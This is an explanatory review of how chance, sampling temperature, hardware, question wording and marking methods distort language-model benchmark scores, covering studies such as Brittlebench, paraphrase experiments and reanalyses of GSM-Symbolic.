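The guess that errors scatter fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to a factual question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. They used a program to check whether two answers implied each other, and if so, treated them as meaning the same thing.

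This definition includes some errors that are only nearly fixed. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will still give it 15 times in a row in 46% of tests. Even 15 identical samples can't rule out that the model would answer differently as much as 18% of the time. A higher temperature would presumably make the model's answers vary in some of these cases.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), on science questions from SciQ and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They chart the number of errors at each size but don't give an overall rate. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common, or became slightly more so, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. If the pattern holds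 beyond these models, which date from 2024, checking whether samples agree will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

The researchers then tested whether existing detectors could spot the errors. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so that 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

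| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. The probe in the table was trained on the other set of questions.

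Across four models and both sets of questions, disagreement among samples scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting the errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting the self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for agreement among samples and then used disagreement to detect them. Scores can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little, while these wrong ones hardly ever do. I would put more weight on the probe's fall from 0.91 to 0.73, because the definition doesn't force it. It means that even inside the model, self-consistent errors look more like knowledge than varying ones do.

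Asking a second model helps because models mostly don't share their self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A tester without an answer key may learn more from asking a different model once than from asking the same model another fifteen times. Tan and colleagues don't know where the errors come from, though they suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one source.

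### Three kinds of noise in a benchmark score

With an answer key, the tester can measure how much of a score is due to luck. Wang divides this luck into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would contain a few more easy or hard ones. The variances of the two add up to the total variance, just as the variances within and between wordings do.

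We can estimate them from a grid of marks with one row per question and one column per sampled answer. For example, the model might answer three questions four times each and get 4, 2 and 0 of the answers right.

1. Take the variance within each row (0, 0.25 and 0) and average the three, which gives 0.083. Correcting for the limited number of samples multiplies this by 4/3, so the prediction variance is 0.111.
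2. Take the variance of the row averages (1, 0.5 and 0), which is 0.167. The same correction subtracts a third of the 0.083, which leaves a data variance of 0.139.
3. Add the two. The total is 0.25, which is also the variance of all twelve marks taken together.

Dividing a variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one.

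Many evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and report how much the overall score varies. This method leaves out data noise, and it estimates prediction noise poorly because it discards each question's results. In Wang's simulation, with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this method's estimate of prediction noise was about 500 times that of the estimate from the grid.

Data noise matters even when a model never changes its answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If both models are deterministic, resampling will reproduce the two-point gap every time, but a fresh set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, because each model's score would typically change by about five points.

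Much of the data noise cancels when two models answer the same questions and the tester compares them question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unlucky set drags both of them down. The effect is large on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that score around 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
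|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Question by question, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Question by question, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in these comparisons, by a margin that depends on the benchmark. Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two versions of one model in training, tested on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. Averaging 36 answers per question in that comparison would cut the total standard error to about a quarter, so the tester could detect differences about a quarter of the size.

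When someone tests two models on a concept with one answer per question, a small difference in scores is usually meaningless until they resample. Resampling can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model is right 60% of the time and another 61%, enough samples will show that they differ, but the tester still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

### Small mathematics sets

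Chance has distorted scores most on very small benchmarks. AIME, an American math competition, has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random draws. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs.

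A standard deviation of 15 points can't be right for AIME. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot be more than about 9 points, and the highest value in the paper's results for AIME 2024, measured over ten seeds, is 8.9. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Even the lower figures are large. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that many groups have tried to improve, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, its standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

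If the model had a 28.7% chance of solving each AIME question, its score would have a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The actual figure is 4.8, because the model nearly always solves some questions and almost never solves others, and those questions add little to the spread between runs. The squared ratio of the two figures suggests that only about a third of the total variance comes from resampling and the rest comes from differences between questions. This doesn't contradict Wang, whose comparison of two models on the same questions removes most of those differences.

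Several published improvements turned out to be within this spread. Further training of the DeepSeek model had produced three models called Open-RS, with reported gains of 10 to 15%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested them on AIME 2024 over ten seeds and measured scores of 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7%, none significantly better than the original model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the DeepSeek model, did improve on it, scoring 37.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for a benchmark this small.

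Newer results suggest that ten may not be more than enough. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averages its scores over eight answers per question, but they still vary with the seed. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B got 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9% with three different seeds, and the larger OLMo-3-7B-Think got 71.7, 67.9 and 70.8%. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 6 points for evaluations with eight answers per question. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 answers per question, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. These figures roughly fit the theory that quadrupling the number of answers should halve the standard deviation.

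All of these models are small and have middling scores, and the scores of a model that solves nearly everything will vary less. But running more seeds does not reduce the data noise, because 30 questions are still too few to sample mathematics broadly.

### Temperature and the machine

On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature made the answers steadier without making the benchmark more precise.

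For the reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy and more variation between runs, whereas accuracy falls as the temperature rises in the three-token example. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved some scores by up to 15 points. One likely reason is that greedy decoding can get stuck in repetition, a weakness that Wang and colleagues mention, and this has many chances to happen in a long solution. A tester who picks temperature 0 because it looks neutral may therefore be testing the model at a setting where it does badly.

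Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that larger models can vary even at this setting. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, cite measurements by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. Hardware can also affect scores at other temperatures. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and saw AIME scores differ by up to 8 points for one of the small models and 6 for a larger one, even after averaging over seeds, though some of the difference will be chance variation that the averaging did not remove.

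The providers of some reasoning models accept only one temperature. A tester can still resample answers to measure the solve rate at that temperature. But they can't request a greedy answer, which Tan and colleagues' definition of a self-consistent error requires, or check whether an answer that stays the same across samples would still do so at a higher temperature. They also can't change the temperature to match another model's, so part of any difference between the two models' results may come from the difference in temperature.

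### Is the distribution the thing to study?

Joshi and colleagues think it is misguided to try to make models answer identically every time. They argue that a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and that a greedy answer is only one of them. Evaluators who look only at the greedy answer will miss abilities that show up in other samples, as well as rare but dangerous failures. The researchers think the whole distribution should be studied, because variation among answers is information about the model.

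The model in the three-token example gives the correct answer, 72, a probability of about two thirds and 24 a quarter. Greedy decoding would score it as perfect. Another model might give 24 a probability of 46% and 72 a probability of 45%, and greedy decoding would score it as completely wrong. Neither score describes its model well, and resampling would correct both.

Their first experiment supports their case less well than their argument does. They gave 17 models, including GPT-4o and several Llamas, four language tasks from an older benchmark called GLUE, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each task came in its original wording and in three altered versions meant to keep the right answer the same. The researchers scored each model once on its greedy answer and once on a majority vote of ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. They then divided the average accuracy on the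 altered versions by the accuracy on the original, so a ratio of 1 means the changes did not lower average accuracy. Depending on the task, GPT-4o's ratio was 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy answers and 0.87 to 0.93 with votes. Most other models also did better with votes, with exceptions such as Vicuna-7B on the film reviews.

The comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of answers, since it sets one greedy answer against a vote of ten randomly sampled ones. The vote also helps more than expected. If a model replies with a label straight away, greedy decoding already picks the most probable label, and a vote of ten samples is only a noisy way to find it. The gain must come from elsewhere, perhaps from text that the models wrote before the label. A ratio can also rise because accuracy on the original wording fell. Some reported numbers also conflict. The paper puts LLaMA-3 8B's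 voted ratios between 0.89 and 0.96, but lists 0.80 and 0.86 among them.

A bigger problem for the thesis is that a vote discards the distribution of answers. A model whose samples split six to four gets the same mark as one whose samples are unanimous. Solve rates for each question would have tested the idea better. The researchers recorded how much the samples disagreed but left this out of the main comparison.

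Each temperature also produces its own distribution of answers, so there is no single distribution to study. The researchers cut off the least likely tokens, which can remove the rare failures they worry about. If a server's arithmetic were made reproducible, as Thinking Machines proposes, a tester could still draw a hundred different answers with a hundred different seeds, and someone else could reproduce all of them.

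The solve rate is useful for claims limited to what it measures. Forty correct answers out of forty put the true rate above about 93%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the model's reliability on one exact text, at one temperature and on one system.

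## Studies that reword the question and keep its meaning

### Early evidence on layout and wording

A high solve rate on one version of a question doesn't tell us how a model will do on another version that asks the same thing, and even the layout can matter. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024) gave open models few-shot prompts, which include some solved examples before the question, and changed details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect at tens of percentage points of accuracy. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues argued that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model.

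McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict text should do better when the task, the input and the correct output are all common kinds of text. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. This example changes the answer as well as the question, so it isn't a rewording, but the same reasoning predicts that a model will do worse when someone asks a familiar question in unusual words.

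### Making and checking rewordings

People, rules and language models can all produce rewordings. Elazar and colleagues wrote and collected theirs by hand, which limited the number to 328. A rule such as "add five spaces" can change a whole benchmark in seconds, but it works regardless of meaning. A language model is almost as fast and usually writes natural sentences. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write almost 265,000 paraphrases, five for each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks.

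A paraphrase can easily drop words that determine the answer. The Natalia problem might be reworded as "In May Natalia sold half as many clips as the 48 she had sold in April. How many did she sell?" This version omits "in total", so 24 is now the more natural answer, and a tester who still expects 72 would mark a careful reader wrong. Programs that reword questions by rule can make similar mistakes. If a program deletes "to" from "the price rose to 20 dollars", the sentence now means that the price rose by 20 dollars.

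Thakur and colleagues at IBM give an example that may have this fault. The original is a GSM8K problem about the total thickness of four books, the first 31 mm thick and the second 50 mm. One rewording splits it into smaller questions, such as how thick the third book is. The model Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, and the researchers counted this as an error. The paper leaves out part of the rewording, and the part it prints contains none of the measurements. If the full version doesn't contain them either, Phi-4 was right. This kind of rewording turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, more than any other kind in the study, and missing information may account for some of these errors.

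The instructions to the paraphrasing model can also make a question unanswerable. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. One of their benchmarks, HellaSwag, gives the beginning of a text and asks which of four continuations comes next. A paraphrase that completes the text could leave no option that fits.

A tester therefore needs to check that the rewordings keep the question's meaning. One easy check is to compare the embeddings of the original and reworded questions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found an average similarity of 0.962 (the maximum is 1) between questions and their altered versions. This is weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same, because Huang and colleagues' search matched edited problems to their originals even when a changed condition required a different method.

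Another language model can make a more specific check. Thakur and colleagues used one to judge whether a reader who had never seen the original question would reach the same answer, but no human checked its verdicts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used two judges and discarded a rewording if either objected. This removed 23 of 285 rewordings (8%), even though a recent model had written them. Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks for later. They argued that their paraphrases were sound partly because each additional one produced more varied answers, but faulty paraphrases would also make the answers more varied.

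Romanou and colleagues had three experts examine samples of the changes most likely to damage a question, such as typos and deleted words, and judge whether the question still had the same answer. GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 94% of the time, then judged 2,400 altered questions and found only five that had lost crucial information. For paraphrases, the annotators instead rated quality from 1 to 5, and about 98% of ratings were 4 or 5. These ratings are reassuring, but a fairly good paraphrase can still lose a condition.

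### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues developed mainly at Meta, measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt. The researchers applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA). They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

| Group | Changes |
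|---|---|
| Word level | Typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines at both ends of the prompt |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, or a free rewrite |

Some of these changes are more like damage than rewording. For example, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo by default, so the model has to decipher the question before answering it.

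The next table shows the change in average accuracy over the six benchmarks, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
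| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | −14.8 | +3.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the largest drop was about 12%, but some drops in the detailed results are clearly larger. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may even make a question easier, because it standardises the language. They cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found that models consistently did worse on instructions that people had paraphrased.

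Padding produced the largest drops, but they may not show a failure to understand the question. When the prompt included solved examples, adding quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's score to 10.7%, much worse than guessing among four or five options. The most likely explanation is that the marking program, which looked for the answer inside a special tag, often didn't find one. A second set of results for the open models, apparently scored from the probabilities of the answer options, has different baselines (54.8% for Qwen3-32B). In that set, padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 9.5 in the first.

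In a further test, on programming problems, the researchers split words in the prompt. Models copied the splits into their code, writing things like "return numbe r", so the programs failed even when their logic was right. Qwen-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%.

### Separating difficulty from wording

To separate difficult questions from sensitivity to wording, Romanou and colleagues use the law of total variance again. Applied twice, it gives three parts:

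total variance = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of a question + average variance between runs of a wording

The calculation is like Wang's, with wordings in place of repeated samples.

Measuring the third part, sampling noise, requires several runs of the same wording, and the researchers ran each wording only once. They assume the noise is negligible because the answers were nearly deterministic, and they call their figure for wording an upper bound. The assumption is safe when a program compares the probabilities of the options, since nothing is drawn at random. It is less safe for commercial models, whose answers can vary even at temperature 0, and any such variation would be counted as sensitivity to wording.

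Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and for more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares also depend on how much a model's average differs between questions, so they don't measure how much of a score depends on wording. For example, a model that is given 16 versions of each question and always fails exactly one would score 94%, and wording would account for all of its variance because every question has the same average. A second model might fail every version of half the questions and one of the 16 versions of each remaining question. Wording would account for only 12% of its variance, although it is just as sensitive to wording on the questions it can answer.

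The share also depends on the benchmark. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and for less on the other four. Romanou and colleagues think that many models are about equally competent on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in how sensitive they are to wording. Guessing could also explain the larger share, especially on GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions are difficult. If a model guesses among four options and every edit changes its guess, all of the variance comes from wording.

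### Lower scores, similar rankings

Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models benchmark questions in their original wording and in five paraphrases, keeping the instructions and the order of the answer options the same. Depending on the benchmark, between 15 and 30% of questions received at least two different answers across the six versions.

Accuracy usually fell on the paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original questions than on the paraphrased sets, five did about the same on both, and one did worse on the originals. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was about 59% on the originals and 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, though these averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

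One explanation is that the models had seen the original questions in training. The researchers found a slight tendency for more models to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. But the correlation was not significant, and six benchmarks are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation. The paraphrases may also have been slightly worse questions than the originals.

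Lunardi and colleagues' rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Rankings appeared less stable in Brittlebench, where a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but one swap between two nearly equal models is enough to alter an order. Such swaps hardly affect τ in a ranking as long as Lunardi and colleagues', whose models ranged from 24 to 87% in average accuracy. Paraphrases also disturbed the Brittlebench rankings much less than quotation marks did.

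Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain the negative correlation. Some of the weakest models may have always chosen the same option number, so no paraphrase could change their answers. This would explain why four of them have the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, to the nearest percentage point.

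### When the marking is at fault

A marking program often requires a particular form of answer. One that takes the last number in the reply will accept "72 clips" but reject "She sold 72 clips, 24 of them in May". If one wording of the question tends to produce the first reply and another the second, the model will look sensitive to wording even though it halved and added correctly both times.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way they asked for an answer, but kept the question the same. The researchers compared the usual marking methods with marking by a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. For multiple-choice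 questions, the usual method compared the probabilities of the options and did not use the reply.

The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Gemma-2 9B scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template with the usual method, and using the judge cut the standard deviation from 28 points to 0.5. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable. The average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

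A language model isn't always necessary for marking answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and marking with it gave almost the same stability as marking with a language model. On GSM8K, a tester can get most of the benefit of a language model by making sure that the program finds the right number in each answer.

Some sensitivity remained even when people did the marking. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, the model answered 27% of questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The share was 48% on GPQA and 32% on MATH. The average score can still stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

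Hua and colleagues' objection therefore applies best to large swings in average scores caused by formatting, perhaps including many of the earlier ones. It is harder to apply to the results of Lunardi and colleagues, who also used a rigid method, taking the model's most probable next token as its answer. They used the same instructions for originals and paraphrases, so misread answers should have lowered both scores. Hua and colleagues did not paraphrase the questions, so their finding of stable averages doesn't contradict the drop that Lunardi and colleagues found.

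### Models that reason before answering

Models that write out their reasoning might cope better with rewording, since they can restate a confusing question before solving it. Romanou and colleagues found a small benefit when they tested Claude Opus 4.5 on three of the most harmful word-level changes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 92.0 to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0 to 90.6% with it, so reasoning reduced the loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. A judge model also rated the reasoning lower when the question had been changed.

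GPT-5's drop of nearly 5 points under free paraphrasing is less informative about reasoning, because the researchers ran the model with minimal reasoning. The size of the drop is also uncertain. For the most harmful type of paraphrase, it was 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4.

Two other studies found little effect. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, on a small Qwen model trained for reasoning. The model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems changed only modestly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reworded questions about what a model would attend to first, and asked each reworded question four times. It found no reliable shift in the choices of four current models, even at the lowest reasoning setting. But these questions were about priorities,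 so a steady choice doesn't show that a model has learned a concept correctly.

Reasoning can also increase sensitivity to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers models that score a robot's actions against an instruction. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to how the instruction was worded, but made GPT-5.1 less sensitive. Larger models within a family also tended to be more sensitive.

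Studies of older open models reported large swings in scores when questions were reworded. Average scores no longer typically swing that much when the marking is sound, and paraphrasing now often lowers them by a few points or not at all. There is no consistent evidence that reasoning explains the smaller effect, and results on individual questions can still change when the average stays steady.

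### One answer per wording

Thakur and colleagues report much larger effects, and their results show the risk of collecting only one answer per wording. They tested eight open models on GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. The models reasoned step by step at temperature 0, and a language model marked the answers. For each model, the researchers calculated the usual score on the original wording, a worst-case score that counts only problems solved in every wording, and a best-case score that counts problems solved in at least one.

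GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 94.8% on the original GSM8K problems. Across rewordings, its worst-case score was 38.0% and its best-case score was 99.0%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording.

However, occasional slips could produce a similar range. At temperature 0 the same text should nearly always give the same answer, but a different text leads to different working, so a slip may appear in one version and not in another. The paper gives the average number of rewordings as about 13 in one place and 20.2 in another, which makes about 14 or 21 versions with the original. If GPT-OSS-20B had a 94.8% chance of solving any version of any problem, with independent errors, it would solve all 14 versions 47% of the time and all 21 versions 33% of the time. The measured 38.0% lies between these two predictions, even though the calculation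 assumes that all wordings are equally hard.

Best-case scores can overstate what a model knows. On four-option questions, random guessing would get at least one of 21 versions right 99.8% of the time, so a high best-case score on MMLU is poor evidence that a model has knowledge the original wording failed to bring out. Starting scores also largely explain the finding that strong models lose more than they gain, since a model that starts at 95% can lose up to 95 points but gain at most 5.

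The differences between kinds of rewording are better evidence of a real effect. Adding whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting the problem into smaller questions made 48.9% wrong, and the most harmful changes were largely the same across models. Extra whitespace changes none of the words, so 11.7% roughly indicates how often an answer changes for reasons that have little to do with phrasing. A much higher rate suggests that the rewording is harder to follow, or that it no longer contains the whole question.

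Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small effect. If two answers are almost tied, a rewording can turn the greedy answer from right to wrong while changing the solve rate by only a point or two. Near ties probably don't explain all the failures, since rewording also broke 18.5% of the answers in which the model had given its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. But a high average over a long solution can hide one very uncertain step.

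A fall in average accuracy over many questions is more convincing than a single changed answer. Suppose a tester samples one answer to each of 1,000 questions, rewords them all and samples again. If 150 answers go from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points. If the rewording had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal, and a gap of 50 would be about three standard deviations from zero. The tester can conclude that this set of rewordings is harder for the model, but can't tell which of the 150 lost answers would have changed if the original questions had been sampled again. The fall also doesn't show whether the model lacks a concept, misread a sentence or was given a faulty paraphrase.

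Someone testing a single concept doesn't have a thousand questions to average over, so they need several samples of each wording. Zhou and colleagues, for example, drew 40.

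## GSM-Symbolic and the reanalyses of its results

A model that remembers the answer to a question can still use it when the question is reworded, but not when new numbers change the answer. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested models on thousands of school math problems with new names and numbers. They concluded that language models do not genuinely reason, a claim that reached millions of people online and that researchers are still arguing about.

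### From problems to templates

GSM-Symbolic turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. In one of the original problems, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls were in the tube? The first three numbers add up to 48, so the answer is 14.

The template replaces each number with a slot and a range to draw from. The last column shows a problem generated from the template, in which the woman is called Valeria.

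| Slot | Original | Range | Valeria's toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100–500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 90 |

Templates also include conditions, such as requiring a number to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number. The team read ten instances of every template and later rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

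Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 instances from each of 100 templates and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each containing one instance of every template. They tested 25 models on these questions, from small open models to GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. The prompt contained eight solved examples, and the models answered each question once with greedy decoding. The two o1 models were the exception, because OpenAI did not let users control their decoding.

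Every model therefore has 50 scores. Phi-3.5-mini's highest and lowest scores were about 15 points apart, and Gemma2-9B's were more than 12 points apart. This spread comes from the changed names and numbers, not from resampling, since no model answered the same text more than once.

### What changed the scores

Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the 100 original questions than they did on average on the new versions. When the researchers changed only the names, the scores still varied, but the score on the originals was near the middle of the range. Changing the numbers lowered the average and increased the spread, and changing both names and numbers did so even more.

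They also made some problems longer or shorter. In one, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents after that, so an hour costs $31. Without the price cut it would cost $36. A harder version adds another cut, to 30 cents after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The hardest also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which makes it $18. These are average scores, in percent, for four of the models:

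| Model | One clause removed | Standard | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They argue that new names and numbers shouldn't affect a model that reasons this way, because the steps are the same. They think the models instead match problems to similar ones in their training data and imitate the steps. They suggest contamination as one reason the models score higher on the original questions.

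o1-preview's accuracy stays roughly flat as the problems get harder, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about language models in general. The researchers acknowledge that this model did well at every level of difficulty, and they base their case against it on problems that contain irrelevant information.

### How much spread chance would produce

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* is a reanalysis by three researchers, published by the same machine learning conference that accepted the GSM-Symbolic paper. They started by asking how much a model's score should vary if nothing unusual is going on. If a model has a chance p of solving each of 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of its score is:

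√(p(1 − p)/100)

For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.821, this gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the measured value was 3.4. For GPT-4o it gives 2.2, and the measured value was 1.9. The best and worst of 50 scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a 15-point gap between them for Phi-3.5-mini is about what we should expect.

The measured spread is slightly smaller than the formula predicts because all 50 sets contain the same 100 templates. By the law of total variance, only the variation within templates contributes to the spread between sets.

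The spread in scores adds almost nothing to what the average already shows. It can't distinguish a model that imitates solutions from one that reasons well but makes arithmetic mistakes. The variation may still matter, and it would be useful to know why a model that gets 82% of problems right fails on the others.

The same formula predicts more spread as scores fall towards 50%, so the ICLR Blogposts reanalysis attributes the growing spread on longer problems to lower accuracy. This is mostly right, but some of the measured spreads are larger than the formula predicts. Gemma2-9B-it's scores on the hardest version had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, when 100 independent questions should give at most about 4.9, and neither GSM-Symbolic nor the reanalysis explains the difference.

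The reanalysts also point out that longer problems need more calculations, so a model that always chooses the right method would still make more mistakes. This explains less of the fall than they suggest. If every extra clause added the same risk of a mistake, each would reduce the score by the same proportion, but for Gemma2-9B-it the three steps across the table multiply the score by 0.94, 0.86 and 0.61. Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the equations in this model's solutions and found 98.3% correct on the standard problems and 97.1% on the hardest, a difference far too small to halve the score. However, the added clauses can also introduce harder ideas, as a discount that applies only above $10 is harder to handle than a fixed price per minute. The fall shows that the model struggled with more complicated problems, which could happen whether it was reasoning or imitating.

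### Is the drop larger than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop by comparing each model's 50 scores with its score on the originals, which they treated as exact. Phi-3.5-mini's 50 scores average 82.1%, with a standard error of about half a point, so its 88.0% on the originals appears to be about twelve standard errors away. But the 88.0% is a single result on 100 questions, and the model's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 93%.

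The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in the scores on both the original questions and the new versions. At the usual 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1) and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant difference.

Two of those four results probably come from mistakes in the published table. It gives Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version the same average on the new problems, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version also have identical figures. When another group reran the benchmark, Gemma-7B got 47.7% on the new problems, almost the same as on the originals, and Llama3-8B did worse on them instead of better.

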